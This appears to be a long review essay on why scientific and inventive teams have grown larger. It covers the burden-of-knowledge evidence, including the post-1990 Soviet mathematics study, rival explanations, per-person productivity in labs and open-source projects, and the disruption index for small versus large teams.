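### Great inventors and mathematicians

The trend toward later starts also appears among the most successful researchers. In *Age and Great Invention*, Jones (2008) studied 544 Nobel Prize winners and 286 inventors from almanacs of technology. Their average age when they did their great work rose by about six years over the 20th century, or about eight after adjusting for field and country of birth. Using census data for the American cases, Jones attributes about 40% of the eight-year rise to the ageing of the whole population and 60% to a change in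 when people are productive.

That change came almost entirely at the start of careers. The estimated age at which great innovators became active rose from about 23 in 1900 to 31 in 2000, while productivity in middle age and later hardly changed. Better health in old age therefore can't explain it. Nobel laureates were also about four years older when they finished their doctorates at the end of the century than at the beginning.

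The world wars interrupted the training of some future laureates, which makes it possible to test whether training matters. Those who were between their first degree and their doctorate when either war broke out finished the doctorate about two years late. Those caught by the Second World War also did their great work two to three years late, but the First World War had little effect on when laureates did theirs. People apparently had to make up the training they lost, which shows that training is necessary but not that the amount required has grown.

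One rival explanation is that scientists now need a reputation to win grants, so they spend longer as apprentices. Jones replies that prize-winning economists, who have little need for large grants, also did their great work at increasingly older ages.

Brendel and Schweitzer (2019), in *The Burden of Knowledge in Mathematics*, looked for the same pattern in a field that uses almost no equipment. They followed 48,851 researchers who published in ten leading journals over 64 years. Over that period, the age at which mathematicians first published in these journals rose, solo articles cited more earlier work, and articles had more authors. Counting references only in solo articles was sensible, because additional authors might add their own. But first publications could come later because leading journals became harder to get into, rather than because mathematics became harder to learn, and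 solo articles could cite more work because searchable databases make it easier to find. In a companion study of economists over 45 years, *A burden of knowledge creation in academic research*, Schweitzer and Brendel (2021) also found that first publications came later over time.

Rising incomes alone could lengthen education, so the case for the burden-of-knowledge account depends on researchers both starting later and having narrower expertise. The evidence for narrower expertise is the weaker of the two. These trends also coincided with many other changes in research over the same decades. A better test would compare fields where knowledge grew suddenly with fields where it did not.

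### The Soviet mathematics released in 1990

The end of the Soviet Union's isolation nearly provided that test. Soviet mathematicians were among the best in the world, but the government restricted their travel, foreign publications and access to foreign journals, and few Western researchers read Russian. From about 1990 their work spread quickly. Persi Diaconis, a Harvard mathematician, told the *New York Times* that he had been stuck on one problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in America who might know the answer. Then a Soviet mathematician told him that Soviet researchers had already studied such problems at length.

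Agrawal, Goldfarb and Teodoridis (2016), in *Understanding the Changing Structure of Scientific Inquiry*, used this release to test the burden of knowledge. The numbers here come from their earlier draft, *Does Knowledge Accumulation Increase the Returns to Collaboration?* (2013). They ranked 33 subfields of theoretical mathematics by the ratio of Soviet to American papers in the late 1980s. They compared the three where Soviet work had been strongest (integral equations, Fourier analysis and partial differential equations) with the three where it had been weakest (geometry, manifolds and commutative algebra). They removed papers with Soviet authors so that new partnerships with Soviet mathematicians could not produce the result.

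| | Authors per paper, 1970–1990 | Authors per paper, after 1990 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong Soviet subfields | 1.34 | 1.78 | 33% |
| Weak Soviet subfields | 1.26 | 1.55 | 23% |

Teams grew an estimated 8% or so more in subfields where Soviet research was strong than in the others, after adjustment for fixed differences between subfields and years. The gap between the two groups had been stable for the two decades before 1990. An explanation based on email or travel would have to show why barriers to collaboration fell more for people who studied Fourier analysis than for those who studied manifolds, and only after 1990.

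Two further results support the proposed mechanism. In a sample of 1,012 papers, references to Soviet journals rose by 0.4 per paper more in the strong Soviet subfields than in the weak ones, and the increase was concentrated in papers with more authors. Researchers in the strong subfields also became more specialised. The number of detailed subject codes they had published under in the previous five years fell by 7% relative to researchers in the weak subfields. When Agrawal and colleagues followed the same individuals over time, the fall was only about 1%, so most of the change came from different people entering the field. That fits a theory in which researchers choose their breadth during training.

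The main weakness is that Soviet mathematicians arrived along with Soviet mathematics, so competition increased as well as knowledge. The economists Borjas and Doran found that American mathematicians whose research overlapped with the newcomers' became less productive, moved to lower-quality institutions and more often stopped publishing. Mathematicians facing more competition might co-write papers to spread their risk, even if the burden of knowledge had not grown. Competition could also produce the apparent specialisation, because someone who publishes fewer papers will usually collect fewer subject codes, and the reported comparison does not adjust for the number of papers.

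Agrawal and colleagues' best evidence against the competition explanation comes from Japan, where there is no record of many Soviet mathematicians arriving. In Japanese journals, teams in the strong Soviet subfields again grew about 7% more. In the more obscure of those journals, which foreign authors presumably use less, the difference was about 10%. The job market for mathematicians is partly global, so these results don't rule out competition, but they make it unlikely to explain the whole effect.

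The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. With only three subfields on each side, one unusual subfield could produce much of the difference, and standard measures of statistical uncertainty are unreliable. When Agrawal and colleagues compared the three strong subfields with all 30 others, the estimate fell to about 5%. When they used the full ranking of 33 subfields rather than two groups, the estimate remained positive but was no longer statistically significant. The gap between the subfields also took about eight years to become significant and was still widening in 2010. Some delay makes sense if new students have to train first, but the gap created by a single release of knowledge should eventually stop widening.

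Agrawal and colleagues estimate that the new knowledge explains 24% of team growth in the strong subfields, which they get by dividing 8% by 33%. Using the 5% estimate instead gives about 15%. Both figures leave out ordinary growth in knowledge, which affected every subfield, so the full share due to knowledge growth could be higher. It could also be lower, because researchers may find it easier to absorb knowledge that arrives gradually than two decades of unfamiliar work all at once.

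### What the rivals predict

Each of the other explanations would also make teams larger, but they differ about where, when and what else should change:

| Explanation | Where teams should grow most | What should happen to individuals |
|---|---|---|
| Burden of knowledge | In deep fields, and after a surge of new knowledge | They start later and become narrower |
| Cheaper communication and travel | Between distant places, as costs fall | They can become narrower, but need not start later |
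| Costly shared equipment | In fields that depend on large machines | No clear change |
| Funding rules | In grant-funded research, after rules change | They may start later if grants require a reputation |
| Rewards for co-authorship | Where careers depend on publication counts | Their names appear on more papers, perhaps across more topics |

Easier communication and travel help people find and work with partners, so each person needs to know less. Narrower expertise is therefore not unique to the burden of knowledge, although some discussions assume it is. But easier communication would not make people train for longer. If anything, people who can rely on distant experts should need less training.

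The timing also limits how much the internet can explain. Teams grew for most of the 20th century, starting long before email. In the US National Library of Medicine's counts for biomedicine, authors per paper rose by about 1.9% a year between the early 1980s and the early 1990s, and by about 2.1% a year from then until the early 2020s. Email and the web spread during the second period, yet growth barely sped up. A steady fall in the cost of phone calls and flights could still have contributed throughout.

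**Equipment.** Adams, Black and colleagues, in *Scientific Teams and Institutional Collaborations*, found that average team size at 110 leading US research universities rose by 50% between 1981 and 1999. Of the 12 fields they compared, mathematics had the smallest teams in 1981 and the slowest growth in the 1980s, while physics and astronomy had the fastest. This is consistent with researchers forming larger teams to share equipment such as accelerators and telescopes. But teams in mathematics and economics also grew by about half between the late 1950s and the late 1990s, although researchers in these fields have little equipment to share except computers.

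Mathematics gives a rough idea of how much teams would have grown without expensive equipment. Over those four decades, average team size multiplied by about 1.5 in mathematics and 2.35 in physics. On a logarithmic scale, teams grew about half as much in mathematics as in physics, so equipment could explain up to about half of the growth in physics. It could explain up to a similar share in medicine, where team size multiplied by almost 2.2. These limits are generous because they attribute every other difference between the fields to equipment, including any difference in how fast knowledge deepened.

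Funding rules could also explain larger teams, since funders can ask for several institutions on one grant or prefer safe projects that need a lot of labour. Such rules should have little effect on companies that pay for their own research, yet in Jones's data teams grew fastest in the category made up mostly of US companies. Grant rules may explain a good deal in particular academic fields, but they can't be the general cause. A direct test would compare similar researchers under two funders, before and after only one of the funders changed its rules.

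Universities that give each author full credit for a paper encourage people to share authorship. Researchers who need many publications for promotion may also join several projects in case some fail. Both habits would put researchers' names on more papers without making their work more specialized, and joining many projects should, if anything, broaden the range of topics they publish on. These incentives probably matter in universities. They are a less plausible explanation for team size in patents, because US law requires the named inventors to have helped conceive the invention, and naming the wrong people can put the patent at risk.

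### When new knowledge replaces old

A more basic objection is that new theories and tools can reduce how much people need to learn. Astronomers spent centuries adding loops to the planets' paths in Ptolemy's Earth-centred model, and mastering the result could take a lifetime. Once Copernicus put the Sun at the centre, later astronomers could ignore most of it. Similarly, a programmer can start a software company without knowing how to make a chip, because buying a laptop gives them the use of the chipmakers' knowledge. On this view, researchers are getting older and teams are growing because academia is in decline, with cautious committees funding established people to do incremental, labour-intensive work.

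The best reply to the objection that new knowledge can replace old is that the theory allows for this, and the data on ages indicate how often it happens. Physicists' ages dipped during the quantum revolution, with no similar dip in chemistry or medicine, and Jones concludes that such revolutions appear to be rare. Even a revolution leaves much of the old knowledge in use. Kepler, for example, worked out the planets' elliptical orbits from decades of observations that Tycho Brahe had made with the old problems in mind.

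The argument about tools is harder to answer. A good tool lets someone use an expert's knowledge without making the expert a co-author, so developing an idea requires fewer kinds of expertise. Teams should then grow more slowly than knowledge, and in some fields they might shrink. Teams have grown in nearly every field despite a century of better tools, so tools have not offset whatever is making teams larger. Some instruments also need a specialist to run them or interpret the output, and that specialist often becomes an author.

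Academic decline explains the patent evidence poorly, because companies own most patents. Industry also has to work harder for the same progress. *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, a review in the newsletter What's New Under the Sun, gives the example of computer chips, where research effort has grown nearly 20-fold since 1971 while the rate of improvement stayed at about 35% a year. This is evidence against a purely academic problem, but it doesn't favour the burden of knowledge over the simpler possibility that people found the easy ideas first. A general decline of universities also wouldn't explain why teams grew faster in Fourier analysis than in commutative algebra after 1990.

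### How much each explanation can carry

The burden of knowledge has the best evidence of any single explanation, because it alone predicts later starts, narrower experts and the response to Soviet mathematics. The Soviet study is also the only evidence here that comes close to showing cause and effect. But the evidence does not show that accumulating knowledge explains most of the growth in teams. A reasonable guess for its share of that growth in mathematics is 15% to 50%. The lower figure comes from the smaller Soviet estimate, and the upper one allows for ordinary growth in knowledge. The share for patents may be similar, though no comparable experiment exists.

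Equipment explains almost none of the growth in team size in mathematics and at most about half of it in physics and medicine. Looser authorship standards and rewards for co-authorship together probably account for less than half of the growth in academic papers, and for much less of the growth in patents. Better communication may have contributed steadily over the whole century, but the biomedical counts suggest that the internet's separate effect was not large. The effect of funding rules is the hardest to measure, and is probably small outside universities.

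These shares need not add up to 100%, because the causes depend on each other. A narrow expert who cannot reach a suitable partner has to abandon the idea, and a cheap phone call is of little use to someone who knows enough to work alone.

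## Do people produce less each when teams get larger?

By simple counts, people usually produce less each when teams get larger. Researchers in larger groups tend to publish fewer papers per head, and programmers on larger projects tend to write less code per head. This doesn't show that large teams slow people down, because output per head also falls when a group takes on students or occasional helpers who slow nobody else down. Simple counts can also make teamwork look more productive than it is, because prolific people attract collaborators.

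Comparing team sizes also requires considering whether a smaller team could realistically have done the same work. If so, the time and effort the larger team spends on coordination matter most. But smaller teams of narrow specialists often lack the range of knowledge the work requires.

### Why groups fall short of their members

In the 1880s Maximilien Ringelmann, a French agricultural engineer, had students pull on a rope attached to a gauge. On average a student pulled with a force of 85.3 kg alone, 65.0 kg in a group of seven and 61.4 kg in a group of 14. A group of seven therefore pulled about 5.3 times as hard as one person. A better-known table that Ringelmann published alongside these results in 1913 shows a steeper fall, to 56% of solo performance in groups of seven and 49% in groups of eight. On those figures both groups do the work of about 3.9 people, so the eighth person adds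 nothing.

The usual name for this shortfall, "process loss", comes from the psychologist Ivan Steiner's *Group Process and Productivity* (1972). Steiner defined a group's actual productivity as its potential productivity, given its members' abilities, minus its process loss. He split the loss into poor coordination and reduced effort. When people pull a rope together, for example, they may pull at slightly different moments, or they may not pull as hard as they would alone.

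Ingham and colleagues (1974), in *The Ringelmann Effect*, separated reduced effort from poor coordination by having blindfolded volunteers pull a rope alone while believing that others were pulling behind them. The volunteers had nobody to coordinate with, but they still pulled roughly 15% less hard when they thought they were in a group of three or more. So people do hold back in groups, at least when nobody can see what each person contributes. Research teams may have less of this problem because a first author's reputation depends on the paper, though the ninth author of 12 has less at stake.

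Coordination is probably the bigger problem in skilled work. Frederick Brooks, who managed development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, argued in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975) that adding people to a late software project makes it later. Newcomers need training from the people who are already behind, and everyone has more colleagues to keep informed. A team of *n* people has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 possible pairs, so growing from five people to ten raises the number of communication links from 10 to 45.

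Brooks's law is narrower than a general argument against large teams, though people quote it as one. Training new people delays projects that add them late, but a project that starts with the same number of people can train them before the deadline is close. The number of links between people grows with the size of any team, but the time those links take up depends on how many of them people use.

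### When each colleague costs 2%

Suppose that keeping up with each colleague takes 2% of a member's working time. Everyone in a team of *n* has *n* − 1 colleagues, so the team's total output, counted in full-time solo workers, is

n × (1 − 0.02 × (n − 1))

| Team size | Links | Time left for own work | Total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 100% | 1.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 92% | 4.6 |
| 10 | 45 | 82% | 8.2 |
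| 25 | 300 | 52% | 13.0 |
| 26 | 325 | 50% | 13.0 |
| 40 | 780 | 22% | 8.8 |

Total output peaks at 25 or 26 people, who together do the work of 13, but output per person starts falling with the second member. The 11th person adds only 0.6 of a worker, because the other ten each lose another 2% of their time. Someone with one urgent project might therefore keep adding people long after each addition has become poor value.

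If the work divides cleanly, splitting the team is much better. Two separate teams of 13 produce a total of 19.8, while one team of 26 produces 13.0. A field can therefore have many researchers working in parallel without this loss of output, although they may still duplicate each other's work.

The peak also depends on everyone having to keep up with everyone else. If each person has to follow only five colleagues, however large the team, each loses 10% and total output rises with every new member. Brooks recommended something similar, a "surgical team" in which a few highly skilled programmers make most of the changes and the others support them.

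The formula also assumes that one person could do the work alone. Suppose instead that a project needs two specialties, and a solo researcher would have to spend half their working time learning the second. Two specialists who each lose 2% of their time to talking would produce almost twice as much per person. Talking would have to take more than half of each specialist's time to reverse that, which is one reason teams can grow even if working in them is inefficient.

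### Groups and individuals in experiments

Experiments can avoid the problem of who chooses to join a team by assigning people at random. *Task complexity moderates group synergy* (Almaatouq, Alsobay and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known recent one. Participants assigned students to dormitory rooms. Each student valued the rooms differently, and there were rules, such as that two particular students could not share a room. An easy version had six students, four rooms and two rules, while a hard one had 18 students, eight rooms and 18 rules. The goal stayed the same, so only the complexity changed.

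The researchers first tested 1,200 people individually. They then assigned 828 of them to solve five more problems, either alone or in groups of three that could chat by text and move different students at the same time. They compared each group with a "nominal group" of three people who had worked separately, using the result of either a random member or the member who had done best in the first round.

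The groups' solutions were better than a random individual's but slightly worse than those of the person with the highest earlier score. On simple problems, groups were no faster than individuals. On the most complex ones, they were as fast as the fastest individual and had a higher score per unit of time than even the most efficient individual. Splitting up the work apparently saved more time than the group lost to discussion.

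This is good evidence that groups become more worthwhile as tasks get more complex, but it doesn't show that each member produced more, because Almaatouq and colleagues did not divide efficiency by the number of people. In the time that three people took to solve one hard problem together, the fastest of three separate workers would also have solved one, and the other two would have been partway through theirs. It would probably be better to keep people apart if they had a long list of problems, but to put them together for one urgent problem unless someone already knew who the best solver was.

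A small follow-up found nearly the opposite pattern. Nederhand, Kervers and colleagues (2026), in *Better together?*, gave the same kind of problem to 85 people, most of them students, and let groups see and hear each other online instead of only typing. Working together improved scores on simple problems and lowered them on complex ones. Perhaps following two other people's speech and expressions takes attention that a hard problem needs. But the experiment had only seven groups at each level of complexity, and fewer participants than the 152 planned. Its complex problem, with eight students, six rooms and eight rules, was also far easier than the hardest one in the 2021 experiment. The result is little more than a reason for caution about how far the earlier finding extends.

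The type of task matters at least as much as its complexity. *The Task Space* reports an experiment in which 1,231 people did 20 different tasks, each at three levels of complexity, alone or in groups of three or six. Groups ranged from three times worse than the best individual to 60% better. If performance on a task can be added up, even a group of three that does 60% better achieves only a little over half as much per member as the best individual. Features of the task predicted much of the variation. On creative tasks, for example, the advantage of groups depended on whether people could objectively check the answers.

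None of these experiments closely resembles a research project, which lasts for months and involves people with different training. Specialists should gain more from working together than strangers with similar skills do, but they also have to explain more to each other.

### What larger laboratories publish

Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, asked biologists who led groups at UK universities how many people worked for them, then counted each leader's papers over the previous five years. The 398 groups averaged 7.3 people, including the leader, and 22 papers. The number of papers rose with group size to the power of 0.57, so a group twice as large published about 48% more papers, or 26% fewer per person.

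That looks like a process loss, but Cook and colleagues found a simpler explanation. When they plotted papers against the number of people other than the leader, a straight line fitted about as well as a curve:

papers over five years = 10.1 + 1.9 × number of other members

Each extra member goes with about 1.9 more papers, whether the group is small or large. Output per person still falls, because the ten or so papers that come with the leader get spread over more people:

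| Other members | Papers in five years | Papers per person, leader included |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15.8 | 4.0 |
| 6 | 21.5 | 3.1 |
| 12 | 32.9 | 2.5 |

In this table, output per person falls by over a third, even though nobody works less well in the larger group. Output per person would also fall in a restaurant that had one chef and kept hiring waiters. The newest member may simply be less experienced than the leader, so a falling average is not evidence that they are holding others back.

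If leaders really produce that much more than others, funding more leaders with small groups would yield more papers than enlarging existing groups, even if nobody is inefficient. Cook and colleagues estimate that this holds unless a typical student or postdoctoral researcher costs less than a fifth as much as a leader. They also warn that appointing more leaders would probably lower the average quality of leaders.

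The papers had 9.3 authors on average, more than the average group had members, so many must have included authors from outside the group. Counting only papers on which the leader was first or last author, which usually marks a leading role in biology, gave almost the same exponent, 0.56. A harder problem is that the survey recorded group size at the end of the five years in which the papers appeared. Some leaders may have had large groups because they had published a lot and won grants, which would make extra members look more productive than they were.

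Other studies of group size disagree. The review *Economies of scale and scope in publicly funded biomedical and health research* lists 12 studies of research teams, not counting those that reached more than one overall conclusion. Three found diminishing returns, three increasing and three constant. Two found that productivity rose and then fell, and one was unclear. Of 13 studies of whole universities and institutes, nine found increasing returns. These two patterns are compatible, because a large institute can share equipment and services among many small teams.

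### When teams produce fewer but better papers

Adams and colleagues studied 110 US research universities and found that scientific output and citations both increased with team size. They interpreted this as a benefit of dividing labour. But universities with strong researchers and plenty of money can also support larger teams, and comparing universities cannot fully separate the effect of those advantages from any effect of teamwork.

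Following individual scientists is more informative. Bikard, Murray and Gans (2015), in *Exploring Trade-Offs in the Organization of Scientific Work*, used annual records for 661 faculty scientists at one university over 30 years. Collaboration was associated with better-cited papers but lower fractional output. Whether that is a loss depends on how much better the papers are. If fractional output falls by 20%, the average paper must be worth 25% more to compensate. Citations are a rough measure of that value, partly because a paper with more authors has more people to promote it.

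In *Multinational Teams and Diseconomies of Scale in Collaborative Research*, Hsiehchen and colleagues (2015) looked at citations per author and found that, among large teams, adding authors brought diminishing returns, while adding countries continued to bring more citations. People from another country may contribute different knowledge or equipment. But they also bring an audience in that country, and researchers may cite compatriots more readily, so the extra citations need not mean better research.

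A team's results also depend on who works with whom. Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019), in *Decoding Team and Individual Impact in Science and Invention*, analysed 24 million papers and 3.9 million US patents. They estimated a citation index for each person from that person's work with different partners, then tested how members' indices combine to predict a team's results. Teams did better than individuals, but the indices of less-cited members were stronger predictors than those of more-cited members. The best single predictor was close to the harmonic mean of the members' indices, which low values pull down.

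For two people with indices of 10 and 40, the ordinary average is 25 but the harmonic mean is 16. With two people of each kind, two mixed pairs score 16 each, or 32 in total, while pairing like with like gives 40 and 10, or 50 in total, before counting any general benefit of teamwork. Output per person can therefore differ by more than half even when every team has two people. This doesn't prove that weaker partners reduce the output of stronger ones, because senior scientists may give their safer or less important ideas to students, and those papers would have had fewer citations whoever wrote them.

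How a team divides its work may matter too. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do more heads imply better performance?*, used contribution statements from over 140,000 papers in PLOS journals to identify who conceived and designed each study. With team size held constant, citations first rose and then fell as the share of authors involved in design increased. This fits the idea that a few people should settle the plan while others carry it out. But contribution statements can credit people out of politeness, just as author lists can, and on some papers everyone may claim a role in the design.

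### Two opposite answers from open-source software

Two research groups at ETH Zurich used public records of open-source projects on the code-hosting site GitHub and reached opposite conclusions about whether people produce less each as teams grow. These records seem well suited to measuring output per person because they show who changed each line of code and when.

Sornette and colleagues (2014), in *How Much is the Whole Really More than the Sum of its Parts?*, found that output typically grew as the number of active contributors to the power of about 4/3, so twice as many people produced about 2.5 times as much, or 26% more each. Scholtes and colleagues (2016), in *From Aristotle to Ringelmann*, found that people produced less each in larger teams, based on 58 projects with more than 30,000 developers in total. Commits (saved sets of changes) per developer scaled with team size to the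 power of about −0.24, so developers made about 15% fewer each when a team doubled. A follow-up, *Analysing Time-Stamped Co-Editing Networks in Software Development Teams using git2net* (2019), notes that the decline was stronger where developers edited each other's code more as their team grew, which suggests that coordination took more effort.

The obvious explanation is that small and large projects differ. In their reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, Maillart and Sornette (2016) argued that increasing returns hold only up to about 30 to 50 developers. Most of their projects had fewer than 50 contributors, while Scholtes and colleagues had chosen projects with more than 50.

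Gut and Goldman (2024), in *Revisiting Aristotle vs. Ringelmann*, tested this by applying each group's method to the other group's projects. The table shows how many projects had increasing returns, meaning that output per person rose with team size:

| Method | Sample of mostly small projects | Sample of larger projects |
|---|---|---|
| Team size over 5 days, as published | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
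| Same method, keeping weak results | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Team size over 295 days, as published | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Same method, dropping the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

Each method gave mostly the same answer on both samples, so the choice of method mattered far more than the choice of projects. Gut and Goldman also found a bias in each method. Sornette and colleagues apparently kept only periods in which the relationship between team size and output was statistically significant, which discarded the weakest relationships and raised the average. Scholtes and colleagues covered each project's whole history, including its first days on GitHub, when one or two people may upload months of earlier work, which makes very small teams look extraordinarily productive.

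After both corrections, about 85% of projects still had increasing returns by one method and 37% by the other. Much of the remaining gap seems most likely to come from counting team members over five days rather than 295, an effect Gut and Goldman did not test.

Suppose four regular developers each make five commits a week. The project becomes popular, and over the next 42 weeks 42 other people contribute one commit each, about one person a week, while the regulars keep up their pace. In a typical week, five people are active and make 21 commits, or 4.2 each. Over the whole period, the team has 46 members, who average fewer than half a commit each per week. Output per person has fallen by 16% on the weekly count and by 91% on the whole-period count, even though none of the regulars has slowed down.

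Short windows bias the result in the other direction. Before a release, the deadline leads more people to be active and each of them to do more. A five-day count would then show output per person rising with team size, even if the extra people did not help the others work faster. Scholtes and colleagues also ran their analysis without people who had made only one commit. That would remove the visitors in this example, but someone with two or three commits causes nearly the same problem.

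Later work mostly supports diminishing returns. Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues (2022), in *Big Data = Big Insights?*, chose 201 projects to cover the full range of team sizes and measured team size and output over the same 42-week windows. They estimated that doubling a team lowers output per person by 22% to 30%. Two of their measures showed possible peaks, at seven and 19 people, but these disappeared once they adjusted for how developers worked together. However, this adjustment may remove some of the benefit of a larger team, because people who edited more colleagues' code produced more and tended to be in larger teams.

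*Oops!... I did it again* (Hoess, Paradis and colleagues, 2025) repeated the main analysis on ten projects with four different data-collection tools. Larger teams produced less per person every time, but how much less depended heavily on the measure. The estimates imply that doubling a team cuts commits per person by about 30%, and changes in the number of functions (reusable blocks of code) per person by nearly half. A measure of the mental effort behind the code fell by more than half per person, which would mean that the whole team did less after doubling in size.

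The tools agree, so the result doesn't depend on one piece of software, but they all share a problem. Researchers divide output by the number of members, then examine how output per member varies with the number of members. Counting people who barely took part therefore makes a team look both larger and less productive.

Open-source developers probably produce somewhat less each in very large projects, but a drop of 22% to 30% per doubling of team size looks more like an upper range than a neutral estimate of the output lost to coordination. For teams of fewer than about 20 people, the evidence doesn't show whether people produce more or less each as the team grows. Gut and Goldman cite work by Murić and colleagues that found increasing returns in projects of that size, though the returns weakened beyond ten members. Productivity was highest where a few developers did most of the work, much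 as in Brooks's surgical team.

### Do productive people attract collaborators?

Studies that count whole papers are biased in favour of teams, because a researcher who publishes a lot can win grants, hire students and choose among people who want to work with them. Suppose that some scientists finish four papers a year and others two, whatever the size of their group, and that funders give the more productive scientists eight assistants each and the others three. Comparing the two groups would suggest that five more assistants double a scientist's output, even though the assistants have no effect on it.

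The way papers are counted can also make collaboration appear to raise individual output. Lee and Bozeman (2005), in *The Impact of Research Collaboration on Scientific Productivity*, found that scientists with more collaborators published more papers when each paper counted fully for every author. When credit for each paper was divided among its authors, the number of collaborators no longer predicted output.

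Researchers have tried to establish whether collaboration makes people more productive or productive people collaborate more. Ductor (2015) followed economists over time and found that co-authorship raised their productivity. Abramo and colleagues (2017) used records of Italian academics and found that productive people went on to collaborate more, while only some kinds of collaboration led to more output later. These findings are compatible, since both effects can operate at once.

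The newest study, *Causal asymmetry suggests productivity underlies scientific collaboration* (Frota, Sampaio Filho and colleagues, October 2026), counted the career publications and distinct co-authors of 26,876 Brazilian researchers who had held a prestigious national fellowship. Researchers with 1% more publications had about 1.3% more co-authors on average.

Frota and colleagues tested whether productivity shapes collaboration or the reverse by looking for the direction in which the data follow a simpler rule. If productivity shapes collaboration, a researcher's publication count should set the expected number of co-authors, with random variation around it. They assumed this variation follows a geometric distribution, whose standard deviation is almost equal to its mean. They grouped researchers by publication count, generated artificial co-author numbers with the right mean for each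 group, and compared these with the real ones. Then they did the same in reverse, predicting publications from co-authors.

The artificial data matched the real data well when productivity came first (p = 0.40) and poorly when collaboration came first (p = 0.01). The evidence against collaboration coming first was clearest in the physical sciences, engineering and biology, and inconclusive in the other five fields. No single field's result would remain significant after a strict correction for running eight tests, but together the results are unlikely to be due to chance.

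Frota and colleagues also compared researchers at different career stages. Inequality in publications rose steadily with years since the doctorate, while inequality in co-authors did not. If early success makes later success more likely, small early differences should widen over time, and they seem to do so more for publications than for co-authors.

The main test is weaker than its p-values suggest, because it assumes that each person's output varies geometrically around an expected value. If co-authors set that expected value, the standard deviation across all researchers would have to be at least about as large as the mean. In the distribution that Frota and colleagues fitted to publications, it is about 87% of the mean. The test would therefore tend to reject the hypothesis that collaboration drives output even if it were true, so long as output varied less than the geometric assumption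 requires.

The study has other limits, most of which Frota and colleagues acknowledge. Career totals don't show whether the publications or the co-authors came first, and the sample includes only successful scientists. Each publication also counts fully for every author, so joining more ten-author papers raises both totals. The number of distinct co-authors is also not the same as team size. A person who writes 50 papers with the same nine colleagues works in teams of ten but has only nine co-authors.

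Stronger evidence comes from collaborations that ended without anyone choosing to end them. *Superstar Extinction* (Azoulay et al., 2010) examines what happened to the collaborators of eminent life scientists who died unexpectedly. The survivors' quality-adjusted output fell by 5% to 8% and stayed lower. They had not become less able or chosen to work with fewer people, so the loss of the collaborator is the most likely cause. This shows that an exceptional partner can make others more productive, which selection alone would not predict. The study doesn't test whether adding an ordinary seventh member to a team of six would have the same effect.

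## What does it mean to say that small teams disrupt and large teams develop?

In *Large teams develop and small teams disrupt science and technology*, Wu, Wang and Evans (2019) argued that small teams more often send a field in a new direction, while large teams more often build on existing work. Counting papers per person doesn't show this difference, because it treats a paper that opens a new line of research the same as one that refines an old result. Citation counts don't show it either, because scientists cite both kinds heavily. Wu, Wang and Evans relied instead on a citation measure called the disruption index.

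### The disruption index

When a paper changes the direction of a field, later authors tend to cite it and ignore the work that came before. When a paper extends earlier work, they tend to cite the two together. To score a paper, researchers collect every later paper that cites it or anything in its reference list, and sort them into three groups:

- **N_F** is the number that cite the focal paper (the one they are scoring) but none of its references.
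- **N_B** is the number that cite both the focal paper and at least one of its references.
- **N_R** is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the focal paper.

The disruption index is then

DI = (N_F − N_B) / (N_F + N_B + N_R)

Suppose 6 later papers cite only the focal paper, 4 cite it together with its references, and 10 cite only the references. The index is (6 − 4)/20, or 0.1. It would be 1 if all 20 papers cited only the focal paper, and −1 if all 20 cited it with its references. Without the 10 papers that cite only the references, the index would be 0.2. Such papers pull it toward zero but can't change its sign. A paper that builds on very famous work therefore usually scores close to zero, because thousands of people cite the famous work for unrelated reasons.

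A disruption score of 0.1 is very high. Wu and colleagues found that 877 Nobel Prize-winning papers averaged 0.10, which is in the top 2% of all papers. A score of zero is at about the 70th percentile. Because scores are clustered so tightly, researchers often compare percentiles instead of raw scores.

Funk and Owen-Smith (2017), in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change*, designed the index for patents. Their working paper, Funk and Owen-Smith (2012), *A Dynamic Network Approach to Breakthrough Innovation*, gives some clear examples. Columbia University's patent on a way of putting new genes into animal cells received nearly 340 citations and scored 0.95, because only one of the patents citing it also cited its predecessors. Monsanto's patent on a soybean that tolerates the company's own weedkiller received 150 citations, all from patents that also cited its predecessors, and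 scored close to −1. The score of Google's PageRank patent rose from near zero to 0.37 over about a decade, so the score also depends on when someone calculates it.

Wu and colleagues contrast two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. The 1987 paper by Bak, Tang and Wiesenfeld introduced self-organized criticality, a theory of how systems such as sandpiles drift toward the point where avalanches happen. Most later papers cite it without the earlier work it built on, and it scores 0.86. The 1995 paper by Davis and colleagues reported Bose–Einstein condensation in a gas of sodium atoms. Bose and Einstein's work had predicted this state decades earlier. Later authors nearly always cite the 1995 paper with its predecessors, and it scores −0.58. A low score does not mean that a paper is poor, since this one earned Wolfgang Ketterle a Nobel Prize.

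The disruption index roughly matches what scientists mean by "disruptive" and "developmental". Wu and colleagues asked 20 scholars from different fields to name papers of each kind. The 104 disruptive papers averaged 0.215 on the index, and the 86 developmental ones averaged −0.011. But people asked for examples will name the obvious ones, so the survey doesn't show that the index can tell which of two ordinary papers is more disruptive.

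### Papers, patents and software

Wu and colleagues collected more than 65 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014. The number behind the main results is smaller, because a work needs citations before it can have a meaningful score:

| | Papers | Patents | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works in the main analysis | 24.2 million | 2.5 million | 26,900 |
| Period | 1954–2014 | 2002–2014 | 2011–2014 |
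| What counts as a citation | A reference in a journal article | A citation added by the applicant | Copying another project's code |
| Fall in disruption percentile from 1 to 50 members | 70 points | 30 points | 50 points |

The dramatic figures in the last row apply to few papers, since 98% have ten authors or fewer. Within that range, 8.6% of solo papers were among the 5% most disruptive, compared with 1.4% of ten-author papers. But ten-author papers were 50% more likely than average to be among the 5% most cited, while solo papers were about as likely to be as five-author papers. The disruption gap was wider among highly cited papers than among rarely cited ones. These figures are per paper. People tend to produce fewer papers each when they write together, so the disruption gap per person may be even larger.

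*SciSciNet*, a large public database for research on science, reproduced both patterns for 48.6 million publications, so the decline in the index is not limited to one database.

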